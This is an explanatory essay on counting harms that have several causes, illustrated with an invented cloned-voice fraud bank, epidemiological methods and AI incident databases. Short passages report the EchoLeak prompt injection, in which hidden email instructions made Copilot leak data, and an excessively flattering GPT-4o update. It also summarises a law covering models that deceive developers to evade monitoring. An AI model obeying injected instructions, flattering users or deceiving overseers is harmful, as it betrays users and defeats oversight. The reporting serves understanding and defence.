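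The extra job cuts attributed to AI could be new, or they could be cuts for which employers would previously have given another reason. It is hard to tell, because a company that replaces staff with software to save money could truthfully cite either AI or cost-cutting. In October 2025, employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI and 50,437 to cost-cutting. The overall total doesn't help much. It rose by about 445,000 between 2024 and 2025, and employers attributed nearly 294,000 of the 2025 cuts to the US government's own cost-cutting drive. The remaining rise of about 151,000 is far more than all the cuts attributed to AI, so the total would look much the same whether those cuts were new or relabelled.

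A company's sincere statement that AI caused its layoffs does not automatically satisfy the but-for test. The company may hand the work of 500 people to an AI system and say so, when falling sales would have forced it to dismiss the same 500 people that year anyway. The announcement gives the reason the company chose to publish, but only its budget from before the decision could show whether it would have kept those workers without the AI system.

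## Harms that have several causes

Even with perfect evidence, a clerk classifying an incident may be unable to pick one cause. Suppose a fraudster calls a bank customer in her son's cloned voice and quotes her account number, which came from a leaked customer file. She would have doubted the call if either the voice or the number had been missing. The clerk knows all this but can enter only one cause. "Cloned voice" and "leaked data" would both be accurate, but each would omit the other cause.

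The competing-risks method attributes a harm to whichever cause produces it first, so it suits causes that could each produce the harm alone. It does not readily fit a loss that required both a cloned voice and an account number, because neither would have been enough to get the money.

### Rothman's causal pies

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described a sufficient cause as a set of conditions that together produce an outcome. Each condition is a component cause, and removing any one of them stops that set from producing the outcome. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie with a slice for each component. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, gives the example of a heart attack in a younger woman, where the slices may include oral contraceptives and smoking. An older man can have a heart attack through a different set of causes that includes neither.

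*The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of an electric lamp, which needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. The lamp stays dark if any of the five is missing, so each is 100 per cent responsible for the light, and together they add up to 500 per cent. The sum of causes' contributions has no upper limit, because every component of a causal pie is counted as fully responsible for the same outcome.

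A component that appears in every pie for an outcome is a necessary cause. In the cholera example from *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, drinking contaminated water is not enough to make someone ill, but it would be a necessary cause if every mechanism that leads to cholera included it. A cloned voice is not necessary for fraud, since most of the bank's victims never heard one. It is a component of some pies, and the bank needs to know how many and what other components they contain.

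*Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiological methods, points out that causal pies address why an outcome happens, while a but-for comparison addresses what would happen if something were different. The two questions can have different answers when a loss has more than one cause.

### Joint, overdetermined and pre-empted losses

Two causes can be involved in one loss in at least three ways. In these invented cases, the last two columns show whether the customer would still have lost her money.

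| | What happened | Without the cloned voice | Without the leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causes | The fraudster needed both the voice and the account number | No loss | No loss |
| Overdetermination | A cloned-voice call and a text quoting her account number arrived together, and either would have persuaded her | Loss | Loss |
| Pre-emption | A cloned-voice caller emptied the account at noon, and a thief with her leaked password found it empty at two | Loss | Loss |

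In the joint case, either fix alone prevents the loss. In the overdetermined case, the bank needs both fixes, and the but-for test gives the odd result that neither cause made a difference. The table shows the same answers for pre-emption, but there only the cloned voice caused the loss, because the thief with the password came too late. The competing-risks method handles this case correctly because it counts only the loss at noon.

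Overdetermination and pre-emption are both forms of redundant causation. Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defend using causal pies to explain it. They want to separate the cases an exposure helped to produce from the extra cases it added. The epidemiologist Charles Poole had objected that the idea is simple, and that comparing outcomes with and without the exposure explains it well enough. For a bank that wants to know how many losses it could prevent, Poole seems right, because it needs only the last two columns of the table. Those columns do not show whether the cloned voice contributed to a loss, which might matter to a court or to the company that sold the cloning tool.

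A written account may not be enough to tell the kinds of redundancy apart. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) simulated accidents in a factory where AI systems command robots. In one version, either of two commands would have caused the accident. In the other, a lock had stopped the second command from reaching the machine. The logs had identical text, so any method that used only the text gave both versions the same verdict and got one of them wrong. A database editor working from two news stories about a fraud has much the same problem.

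Du and Chen also asked language models to name the culprit in simulated accidents that had none. The instructions allowed "NONE" as an answer, but the models named someone in every run. If a form asks for one cause, whoever fills it in will probably name one, even if the event had several causes or none.

### Why the separate shares add up to 57 per cent

Suppose the invented bank now investigates every loss closely enough to know what the fraudster used and what he could have done without. (This breakdown is a new invention, separate from the figures for the four labelling rules.)

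| Losses at the invented bank | Number | Prevented by removing cloned voices | Prevented by removing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice without leaked data, ordinary call would have failed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cloned voice without leaked data, ordinary call would have worked | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloned voice and leaked data, both needed | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Leaked data alone | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Neither | 500 | 0 | 0 |
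| **Total** | **1,000** | **150** | **420** |

A clerk who can record only one cause per loss can label the 80 losses in the first two rows "cloned voice", but has to choose a label for the 120 joint losses. AI's share is 8 per cent if the clerk always labels joint losses "leaked data" and 20 per cent if the clerk always labels them "cloned voice". Splitting each joint loss equally between the two causes attributes 80 + 60 = 140 losses to AI, or 14 per cent.

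The bank could instead estimate what share of losses removing each cause would prevent, assuming nothing else changed, although fraudsters might switch to another trick. Removing cloned voices would prevent 15 per cent of losses, removing leaks would prevent 42 per cent, and removing both would prevent 45 per cent. The two separate shares add up to 57 per cent, 12 points more than the combined figure, because the 120 joint losses are counted in both. Both shares are correct, since either fix alone would have prevented each of those joint losses.

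If the bank removed both causes, 55 per cent of losses would remain. The two shares overlap, so subtracting both from the total gives too low a figure, 43 per cent, for the losses that had other causes.

Overdetermination instead lowers the sum of the separate shares. If 100 customers each received both the cloned-voice call and the text, and either alone would have persuaded them, removing one cause would prevent none of these losses, while removing both would prevent all 100. The separate shares would add up to less than the combined share.

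Each figure answers a different question about the same 1,000 losses.

| Figure | Question |
|---|---|
| 8% | How many losses involved a cloned voice and no leaked data? |
| 20% | How many involved a cloned voice at all? |
| 14% | How many count as AI losses if the bank splits each joint loss equally? |
| 15% | How many would disappear without cloned voices? |
| 42% | How many would disappear without leaks? |
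| 45% | How many would disappear without either? |

The 14 and 15 per cent figures are close only by coincidence. The equal split counts the 50 losses that an ordinary call would also have produced, but only half of the joint losses that removing cloned voices would have prevented. If an ordinary call would have worked in only 10 of the 80 cases, removing cloned voices would prevent 19 per cent of losses, and the equal split would still give 14 per cent.

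### Recording more than one cause

The simplest fix is to add a label for "both". The bank then has rates of 0.8 per 1,000 person-years for cloned voices alone, 1.2 for both, 3 for leaks alone and 5 for neither. Every loss has exactly one label again, so the competing-risks formulas work unchanged. This assumes that the clerk can detect each cause and that, when both causes are present, the loss would not have happened without both. The method also becomes unwieldy, because each further cause doubles the number of combinations. Five causes give 32 combinations, many of which would have hardly any losses.

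Alternatively, the clerk can list every contributing cause, as doctors do on death certificates. Part I of a certificate gives the sequence that led to the death, and Part II gives other conditions that contributed. A full list can show that a condition has been relabelled from a contributing cause to the underlying one, which a record of underlying causes alone would miss. In Australia, dementia rose from the fourth most common underlying cause of death in 2006 to the second by 2013. But Dobson, McElwee and colleagues (2023), in *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data*, report that mentions of dementia elsewhere on certificates fell over the same period, so the rate of mentions anywhere stayed about level.

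Counting every mention of a cause counts some events twice. At the bank, the clerk would record 200 mentions of cloned voices and 420 of leaks, or 620 mentions from 500 losses. *Educational inequalities in all-cause and cause-specific mortality among people with gout* cites simulations in which treating each mention as a separate death made the results look more precise than they were. Counting mentions also assumes that clerks are equally thorough in recording every cause.

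Weights avoid double counting by giving each cause a fraction of the death. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues tried three sets of weights on the 552,571 deaths in France in 2010 in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* (2016). They illustrate the weights with the death certificate of a patient whose underlying cause of death was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

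| Cause on the certificate | Usual method | Equal weights | Half to the underlying cause | Half to the underlying cause, none to the rest of Part I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Part I) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chronic respiratory failure (Part I) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| COPD (Part I, underlying) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes (Part II) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia (Part II) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

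The last scheme ignores pneumonia and respiratory failure because they belong to the process that COPD began. Every column adds up to one, so the total number of deaths stays the same, but the weights greatly affect the death rates for individual diseases. Compared with the usual method, the death rate from diabetes falls by 25 per cent with equal weights and by 9 per cent when half the weight goes to the underlying cause, but rises by 30 per cent under the last scheme.

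Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2017) brought such weights into competing-risks analysis by extending the Cox model, a regression that compares hazards between groups. A joint loss at the bank could then count as half an event for each cause, which gives a cloned-voice rate of 1.4 per 1,000 person-years. In general, if the cloned voice gets a weight w in each joint loss, the number of AI losses is

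80 + 120w.

This covers every value from 80 to 200, so someone has to justify the choice of w. The result also depends on how finely the clerk divides the other causes. If the clerk enters "leaked data" and "stolen account number" as two causes for the same theft, the cloned voice's equal share of a joint loss drops from a half to a third. *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* advises analysts to ignore duplicate mentions for much the same reason.

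Shapley division assigns each cause the average number of losses that removing it would prevent, taken over every possible order of removing the causes. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. At the bank, removing cloned voices prevents 150 losses if done first and 30 if done after removing the leaks, for an average of 90. Removing the leaks prevents 420 losses if done first and 300 if done second, for an average of 360. The two averages add up to 450, the number of losses the bank would prevent by removing both causes.

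AI's share is now 9 per cent if the list of causes includes only cloned voices and leaks. Suppose the bank adds its own practice of sending money instantly to the list, and that a delay would have prevented all 1,000 losses. Dividing each loss equally among its causes then assigns instant transfers a third of each joint loss and half of each of the 30 losses that needed a cloned voice but not a leak. AI's share falls to 55 losses, or 5.5 per cent, although nothing about the calls has changed.

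Shapley division also assigns half the loss to each of two causes, whether the loss needed both or either alone would have been enough. The difference matters to the bank because fixing one cause would have prevented the loss in the first case but not in the second. Du and Chen distinguish the two cases by dropping the requirement that shares add up to one. They first discard causes whose effects never reached the outcome. They then grade each remaining cause as one divided by the smallest number of things, itself included, that would have had to change together to avert the harm. Each cause scores 1 if the loss needed both, and ½ if either would have been enough.

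Du and Chen found that Shapley division was the most accurate existing method they tried for assigning blame when a group of language models working together failed. Its average error was 0.223, compared with 0.589 for a language model that named one culprit and 0.159 for their own system. But they measured error against a standard that assigns blame only to agents that broke a rule they had been given. Shapley division is not designed to measure rule-breaking, so its error here is weak evidence of how well it divides causes.

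### Whether data can settle the weights

Piffaretti and colleagues concede that giving half the weight to the underlying cause is subjective, but add that giving it all the weight is too. Dobson and colleagues tried to remove the subjective choice by calculating weights from the death certificates, giving a contributing cause more weight if it often accompanies the underlying cause. For someone who died of heart disease, for example, diabetes gets more weight than lung cancer would, because diabetes and heart disease often occur together.

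When a death certificate lists one contributing cause, that cause's weight is the proportion of deaths with the same underlying cause whose certificates also list it. Suppose the bank treats the leak as the underlying cause of every joint loss. Leaks are then the underlying cause of 420 losses, and 120 of those also involve a cloned voice, so the voice gets a weight of 120/420, or 0.29. This attributes about 114 losses to AI.

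If leaks alone caused 900 losses the next year instead of 300, and the cloned-voice calls did not change, the weight would fall to 120/1,020, or 0.12, and the number of AI losses would fall to 94. The calculation measures how often the two causes occur together, which is a poor guide to how much the voice contributed to any one loss. Dobson and colleagues reason that diseases that often occur together probably share a causal pathway. That assumption may be reasonable for diabetes and heart disease, but the bank would need an equivalent one about fraud.

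A perfect experiment would not determine how much weight to give each cause either. In such an experiment, the bank would run the same year four times and change only which causes were present.

| Cause removed | Losses remaining | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cloned voices | 850 | 150 |
| Leaks | 580 | 420 |
| Both | 550 | 450 |

The experiment could reveal nothing more about the totals than these numbers. The overlap is 150 + 420 − 450 = 120 losses, but the numbers don't determine whether to attribute half, a third or all of it to the cloned voice. Shapley's method divides the overlap equally because it follows a fairness rule that causes in the same position should get the same credit.

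The experiment does not even determine the number of joint losses. The table is consistent with the bank's 120 joint losses, but also with 150 joint losses and 30 overdetermined ones, if leaks alone were needed for 270 losses and cloned voices alone for none. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* makes the same point about individuals, for whom several mechanisms often fit the same effect. An analyst who needs weights should therefore say what they are for and show how the answer changes with other choices, as the gout study did with three sets of weights. The bank does not need weights if it only wants to know what to fix.

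### What accident records show

Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US safety agencies, to make their simulated accidents realistic. In 11 records a single command was wrong, and in another 11 someone had left out a safeguard. Seven involved a robot starting unexpectedly during maintenance. When an accident involved several failures, it would not have happened without all of them. Du and Chen found no case of overdetermination but included it in their tests because legal scholars and philosophers discuss it.

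This is weak evidence that joint causes are common and overdetermination is rare. The collection is small, and a few of its entries summarize many accidents. An investigator who has found enough to explain an injury also has little reason to ask what else would have caused it. Fraud probably involves more redundancy than factory accidents, because a fraudster can prepare a second trick in case the first fails.

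AI incident databases seem to record few joint causes. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents and recorded every type of failure that applied, for a total of 557. If every incident had at least one, at most 58 (12 per cent) had two or more. French death certificates, by comparison, list an average of 3.4 causes. The databases may show fewer joint causes because they draw on news reports, and journalists, unlike doctors certifying a death, don't fill in a form that asks for contributing conditions.

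Li and colleagues did find some clear joint causes. In several court cases, a language model made up false information and someone submitted it without checking. Li and colleagues judged that both failures were necessary for the harm, so either a more accurate model or a check before submission would have prevented it. A database that allows only one cause per incident would hide one of these remedies.

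In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) also allows an incident to have more than one mechanism. The report describes six. Three are intentional: systems designed for harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but the sources did not show which. The categories add up to more than 200 because some incidents had several mechanisms.

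One of Hoffmann's cases shows how software and people can fail together. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted anyone who looked at the total. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas. Better software or more sceptical reviewers could have prevented much of this harm.

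All six of Hoffmann's mechanisms involve AI, so their overlaps show how AI failures combine with one another and with human mistakes, but not how often AI combines with a background cause such as a data leak. Atherton and McGregor allow the definition of an AI system to include human operators and an organisation's routines, which makes a careless reviewer part of the system. A loss with two causes can then be counted as caused by AI alone.

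### The systems-safety objection

Many accident researchers would object to assigning harm to separate causes. They see an accident as the result of how equipment, people and rules are arranged, and each part may look acceptable on its own. Aviation investigators use a four-level scheme that runs from the pilot's actions, through the conditions and supervision behind them, to the organisation's decisions. If they wrote only "pilot error", the airline might replace the pilot and change nothing else.

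Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply this approach to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and email. They look for causes in the system (its training and the software around the model), in the context (the task, the tools and the information it receives), and in what they call cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction. They stress that "cognitive errors" describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

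EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. It had three causes: the surrounding software did not filter out the instructions, the assistant had access to the inbox, and the model either did not recognise the instructions as malicious or obeyed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Recording the cause as "AI" would be accurate but would not identify which of these to change.

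Some harms occur only when several causes combine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery together. Someone coding this incident for a database who had to choose one change as the cause might pick one that would not have caused the problem by itself.

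The objection is a good reason to stop recording one cause per event and to distrust any figure presented as dividing harm into natural shares. It has less force against the 15 and 42 per cent, because neither requires each loss to have a single cause. Each is the percentage of losses that would disappear after a stated change to the whole arrangement. The bank can use them to decide what to do first. Removing leaks prevents 420 losses and removing cloned voices prevents 150. Once the leaks have gone, removing cloned voices prevents only 30 more, which investigating a single call would not reveal.

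Detailed investigation is also expensive. Ezell and colleagues want logs of what the agent received and did, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. They note that public incident databases contain almost none of this. A bank could perhaps collect such evidence for 20 losses out of 1,000. It would still need to count all its losses to know whether those 20 were typical and whether losses fell after it acted on the findings.

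Comparing many cases can reveal harm that comes from how an AI system and the people using it work together. Hoffmann describes ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, which Chicago police introduced in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. These delays did not depend on the system making a mistake, and an investigator looking into one late arrival might have blamed traffic or a busy shift. Evaluators found the delays by comparing response times across thousands of calls.

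## Unrecorded harms and unknown causes

Comparing thousands of cases, as the evaluators in Chicago did, works only if somebody has recorded them. Some harms are never recorded, for example when the victim of a cloned-voice call is too embarrassed to tell the bank. Others are recorded without a cause, because the clerk investigated but couldn't identify one and left the label blank. Unlike the unreported harms, these can be counted from the bank's records.

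### How uneven recording distorts AI's share

Suppose a researcher cannot see the invented bank's files and relies on news stories about its customers. Cloned voices are more newsworthy than stolen passwords, so journalists report 5 per cent of the 200 cloned-voice losses and 0.5 per cent of the other 800. The researcher finds 10 cloned-voice losses and 4 others, so AI's share appears to be 71 per cent when it is actually 20 per cent.

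Write A and B for the true numbers of AI losses and background losses, and a and b for the probability that a loss of each kind reaches the record. On average,

recorded AI losses / recorded background losses = (A / B) × (a / b).

At the bank, the true odds are 200/800, or 0.25. An AI loss is ten times as likely to reach the record, so the recorded odds are 2.5, or 10 to 4. The reporting rates affect the recorded share only through their ratio, a/b. If journalists reported 0.5 per cent of both kinds of loss, the researcher would expect 1 cloned-voice loss and 4 others, which is the right share. With only five stories, though, chance could easily change it.

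The researcher can undo the distortion by dividing the recorded odds by a/b, but can't learn a/b from the stories. A guess of 5 would give a share of 33 per cent, and a guess of 20 would give 11 per cent. AI incident databases leave out background losses altogether, so b is zero and no correction is possible.

Even an outcome registry can miss most of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission which found that about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. They therefore multiply the 62,000 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI's centre received in 2025 by about 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims. This estimate is probably too high. The research used surveys from 2005 to 2017 that cover all sorts of consumer fraud, while the average investment-fraud complaint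 in 2025 involved a loss of about $118,000. Someone who lost that much is more likely to complain than someone who paid for a worthless diet pill.

A low complaint rate does not by itself bias the share of complaints that mention AI, which was 6 per cent. If victims of AI schemes complain twice as readily as other victims, the true share is about 3 per cent, and if they complain half as readily, it is about 11 per cent. (This assumes that the complaints identify AI correctly, which is a separate problem.)

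### When a trend survives the bias

A constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a total. If journalists report 5 per cent of cloned-voice losses in each of two years and the number of stories rises from 10 to 20, the number of losses has also doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods, provided that the method of measurement stays the same.

Rising press interest breaks the condition. If journalists report 5 per cent of losses in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, the number of stories doubles even if the number of losses stays the same. A new reporting law can have the same effect more suddenly. If a law raised the recording probability for cloned-voice losses from 5 to 20 per cent and did not apply to other frauds, the record would hold 40 cloned-voice losses and 4 others, and AI's apparent share would rise from 71 to 91 per cent. The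 count of AI losses would be more complete, but AI's share would be less accurate.

A trend in recorded harms can also mislead if the mix of harms changes, even when the chance of recording each kind stays the same. Suppose there are 100 large cloned-voice losses and 100 small ones, and journalists report 9 per cent of the large losses and 1 per cent of the small ones, which makes 10 stories. The next year the small losses triple to 300. The number of losses doubles from 200 to 400, but the number of stories rises only to 12.

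Company filings show how strongly public attention can affect reporting. Allmendinger and colleagues tracked the risks that listed companies describe to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that warned of any harm from AI rose from 13 per cent at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Companies began to warn of a new type of AI risk on 972 occasions. Of these, 94 per cent were in 2023 or later, and only 6 per cent came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. The filings contain warnings, not reports of incidents, but a researcher who took the warnings as a sign of harm would conclude that harm had more than quadrupled.

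The FBI's complaint figures do not yet show a trend in AI use, because its report on 2025 was the first to have a section on AI in cybercrime. That report counts investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, but the FBI published no such count for 2024.

### Who and what the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in an AI incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and disclose it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A case must pass every step, so if 60 per cent of cases passed each one, fewer than 5 per cent would reach the database. If people became better at recognising AI's part and 90 per cent passed that step, the database would gain 50 per cent more entries with no change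 in the harm.

Incident databases are most likely to record harm that is sudden, dramatic and plainly connected with AI, and whose victim speaks English and has the means to complain. An example is a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. Bias that comes to light through a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being recorded. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is among the least likely to be recorded, because no one can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender replaces the model before anyone describes the pattern. This ranking is a judgement, because measuring these chances would require a list of the unrecorded cases.

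Atherton and McGregor similarly expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms from routine administration. They warn researchers not to take an absence of records as evidence that a country or sector has no incidents. Counts for a single company need particular care, because a company with many products tends to have more entries, and an editor who merges two records for the same company can change its total without any new incident.

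The AIID also depends on a small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84 per cent). Most of them seem to submit an article when they happen to read about an incident, though some use alerts and searches. If one of the most active contributors stopped submitting or learned a new language, where AI harm appears to occur could change.

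Even harms reported in the news are often missing from human-curated databases. The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository together held fewer than a third of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, and the rest came only from the OECD's automated monitor. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since any duplicate the researchers missed would count as an extra incident.

Company filings do little to fill the gaps in incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the filings of listed companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved, and found that the company had reported the incident in 33 cases (1.7 per cent). Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a single fraud or injury rarely matters to investors in a very large company.

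### Estimating unseen harms from two lists

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. An analyst can estimate the number of harms the same way, using two lists of recorded harms in place of the two catches.

Suppose one invented list of cloned-voice losses has 40 records, another has 30, and 12 losses appear on both. The 40-record list therefore includes 12 of the other list's 30 losses, or 40 per cent. If it also includes 40 per cent of all losses, there must be 40/0.4 = 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ records on the lists and m on both, the estimate is

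N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The two lists contain 58 different losses, so about 42 are on neither. Because the lists are short, the estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 65 to 130 losses in total.

The formula assumes that a loss on one list is no more likely than any other loss to appear on the other list, and that the analyst can recognise the same loss on both. The next table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

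| Invented case | On both lists | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Editors of both lists read the same newspapers | 24 | 50 | 100 |
| Half of all losses could never make the news | 12 | 100 | 200 |
| Analyst overlooks four of the matches | 8 | 150 | 100 |

If the editors of two lists read the same newspapers, a loss on one list is likely to be on the other. This increases the overlap, so the analyst concludes that the lists are nearly complete, even if they aren't. The method can also work perfectly for losses that a journalist might report but miss the remaining losses, which have no chance of appearing on either list. A third list lets statisticians estimate some kinds of dependence between lists, but it doesn't help with losses that all three are bound to miss.

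Nobody seems to have published a two-list estimate for AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have done much of the necessary work, because they had to decide which records in the three databases described the same event. But Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on largely the same sources, which would make the estimate too low. Missed matches would make it too high, because they shrink the overlap between the lists. Allmendinger and colleagues made such misses more likely by telling the language model that grouped the records to keep them apart in doubtful cases, since a wrong merger erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. Because the errors run in both directions, the estimate could not be treated even as a lower bound.

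It would be better to pair a news-based list with one that does not depend on journalists. The invented bank could survey a random sample of customers about fraud and check how many of the losses they mention are in its files. The survey would probably still undercount losses, because a customer who was too ashamed to tell the bank may not tell an interviewer either.

### Losses without a cause label

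Now suppose the bank recorded all 1,000 losses, but the clerk could not find a cause for 200 of them. Of the 800 with a label, 160 are cloned-voice losses.

If labels go missing regardless of cause, the 200 unlabelled losses have the same mix of causes as the other 800, and AI's share is 160/800, or 20 per cent. Without that assumption, the bank can give only bounds, as with the medical-device reports that were too thin to judge. AI's share is 160/1,000, or 16 per cent, if AI caused none of the unlabelled losses, and 360/1,000, or 36 per cent, if it caused all of them. The gap between these bounds equals the proportion of losses without a label, so recording more losses does not narrow it unless that proportion falls.

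Evidence that rules out a cause can narrow the bounds. If phone records show that 90 of the 200 victims received no call, a cloned-voice call cannot have caused their losses, and the upper bound falls to 27 per cent.

Leaving out unlabelled losses distorts a rate more than a share. Even if labels go missing at random, leaving out 40 unlabelled cloned-voice losses reduces the count from 200 to 160 over 100,000 person-years. The cloned-voice rate then comes out as 1.6 per 1,000 person-years instead of 2, because the customers' time still counts in full.

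Gaps of this size are common in death records. *On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure* (Dewan and Kulathinal, 2007) describes a study that had the time of every death but no underlying cause for nearly 20 per cent of them. In a study of motorcycle deaths, 40 per cent of certificates had partial or no information on the cause. The paper lists several reasons for such gaps, including doctors' strikes, deaths without an autopsy, and places where the law does not require a cause to be recorded.

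For AI the gap is often much larger, because someone who does not mention AI may not have ruled it out. Nearly 69,000 of the FBI's 73,000 investment-fraud complaints did not mention AI. If we treat them all as unlabelled, the bounds on AI's share are 6 and 100 per cent.

### Filling in the missing labels

Dewan and Kulathinal assume that causes are missing completely at random, meaning that a blank has nothing to do with the cause of death or with when the person died. Most methods make do with a weaker assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random". It lets the chance of a blank depend on other facts in the record, but not on the cause itself once the analyst has taken those facts into account. Bakoyannis and colleagues state it as

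P(label present | cause, W) = P(label present | W),

where W stands for the other recorded facts, such as the time of the event and the person's age. It follows that among losses with the same W, the unlabelled ones have the same mix of causes as the labelled ones.

Suppose the invented bank's clerk finds phone fraud harder to label than online fraud, because a call often leaves no recording.

| | Labelled losses | Cloned voice among them | Unlabelled losses | Estimated cloned voice among the unlabelled |
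|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 300 | 120 (40%) | 150 | 60 |
| Online | 500 | 40 (8%) | 50 | 4 |
| **Total** | **800** | **160** | **200** | **64** |

The online row covers frauds that began on a website but included a call. Filling in the missing labels within each row gives 160 + 64 = 224 cloned-voice losses, or 22.4 per cent. The unadjusted figure of 20 per cent was too low because phone losses, which involve cloned voices more often, were more likely to lack a label.

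This is called imputation. The analyst can count each unlabelled phone loss as 0.4 of a cloned-voice loss and 0.6 of another fraud. Bakoyannis and colleagues do essentially this, with a statistical model in place of the two rows. Alternatively, the analyst can draw each missing label at random with those probabilities, repeat the analysis with several sets of draws, and average the results. The differences between the sets show how much uncertainty the missing labels add.

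Weighting counts the labelled losses more heavily to account for the unlabelled ones, rather than filling in the missing labels. Two-thirds of phone losses have a label, so each labelled one counts 1.5 times, and each labelled online loss counts 1.1 times. This gives 120 × 1.5 + 40 × 1.1 = 224, the same answer. With many variables, the two methods need different models and can give different answers. Some analysts therefore combine them in a way that gives the right answer in large samples if at least one of the two models is correct. But the combined method still fails if labels are not missing at random.

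For AI harms the assumption is doubtful. The clerk can identify a cloned voice if the copy was poor enough for the victim to notice or if a recording exists. A very good copy is more likely to leave the victim unsure what happened, so the clerk leaves the label blank. Cloned voices would then account for a larger share of the unlabelled phone losses than of the labelled ones, even among customers of the same age who received similar calls. The opposite could happen if the clerk investigates any hint of AI and leaves routine cases blank, and the labelled losses cannot show which pattern holds.

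The bank can at least work out how much it matters. The table below varies the odds that an unlabelled loss involved a cloned voice, relative to the odds for a labelled loss from the same row.

| Odds of a cloned voice among unlabelled losses | AI's share of all losses |
|---|---|
| Zero | 16.0% |
| Half those of labelled losses | 20.0% |
| The same (missing at random) | 22.4% |
| Twice | 25.3% |
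| Five times | 29.1% |
| No limit | 36.0% |

Someone who reports 22.4 per cent should also report this range, or explain why the extreme cases are implausible.

AI incidents with incomplete records can differ substantially from those with complete records. For 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use, Allmendinger and colleagues found no named company or other organisation that had supplied or used the AI system. Malicious use made up 43 per cent of all their incidents but only 8 per cent of those they could match to a company's filings, partly because of the missing names. An analyst who studied only the matched incidents would conclude that criminals play a small part in AI harm.

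The bank's best remedy is to investigate some of the unlabelled losses. Bakoyannis and colleagues describe an HIV programme in East Africa that did not know whether patients who stopped coming to its clinics had died or had left care. Outreach workers traced a small subset, since finding everyone would have cost too much. Suppose the bank picks 50 of its 200 unlabelled losses at random, interviews the victims, and finds that 20 involved a cloned voice. That suggests about 80 of the 200 did, which brings the total to 240, or 24 per cent. Allowing for chance, the share lies between about 21 and 27 per cent. If the interviews settle every case, the bank no longer needs to assume anything about why the labels were missing.

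Interviewing won't help with losses that have the wrong label. If the victim never suspects a copy, the clerk may confidently write "impostor", and nobody will review that loss. Finding such cases requires auditing labelled losses too.

### What reporting laws will and will not mend

Legislators have begun to require reports from AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced models) must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

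- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

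The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

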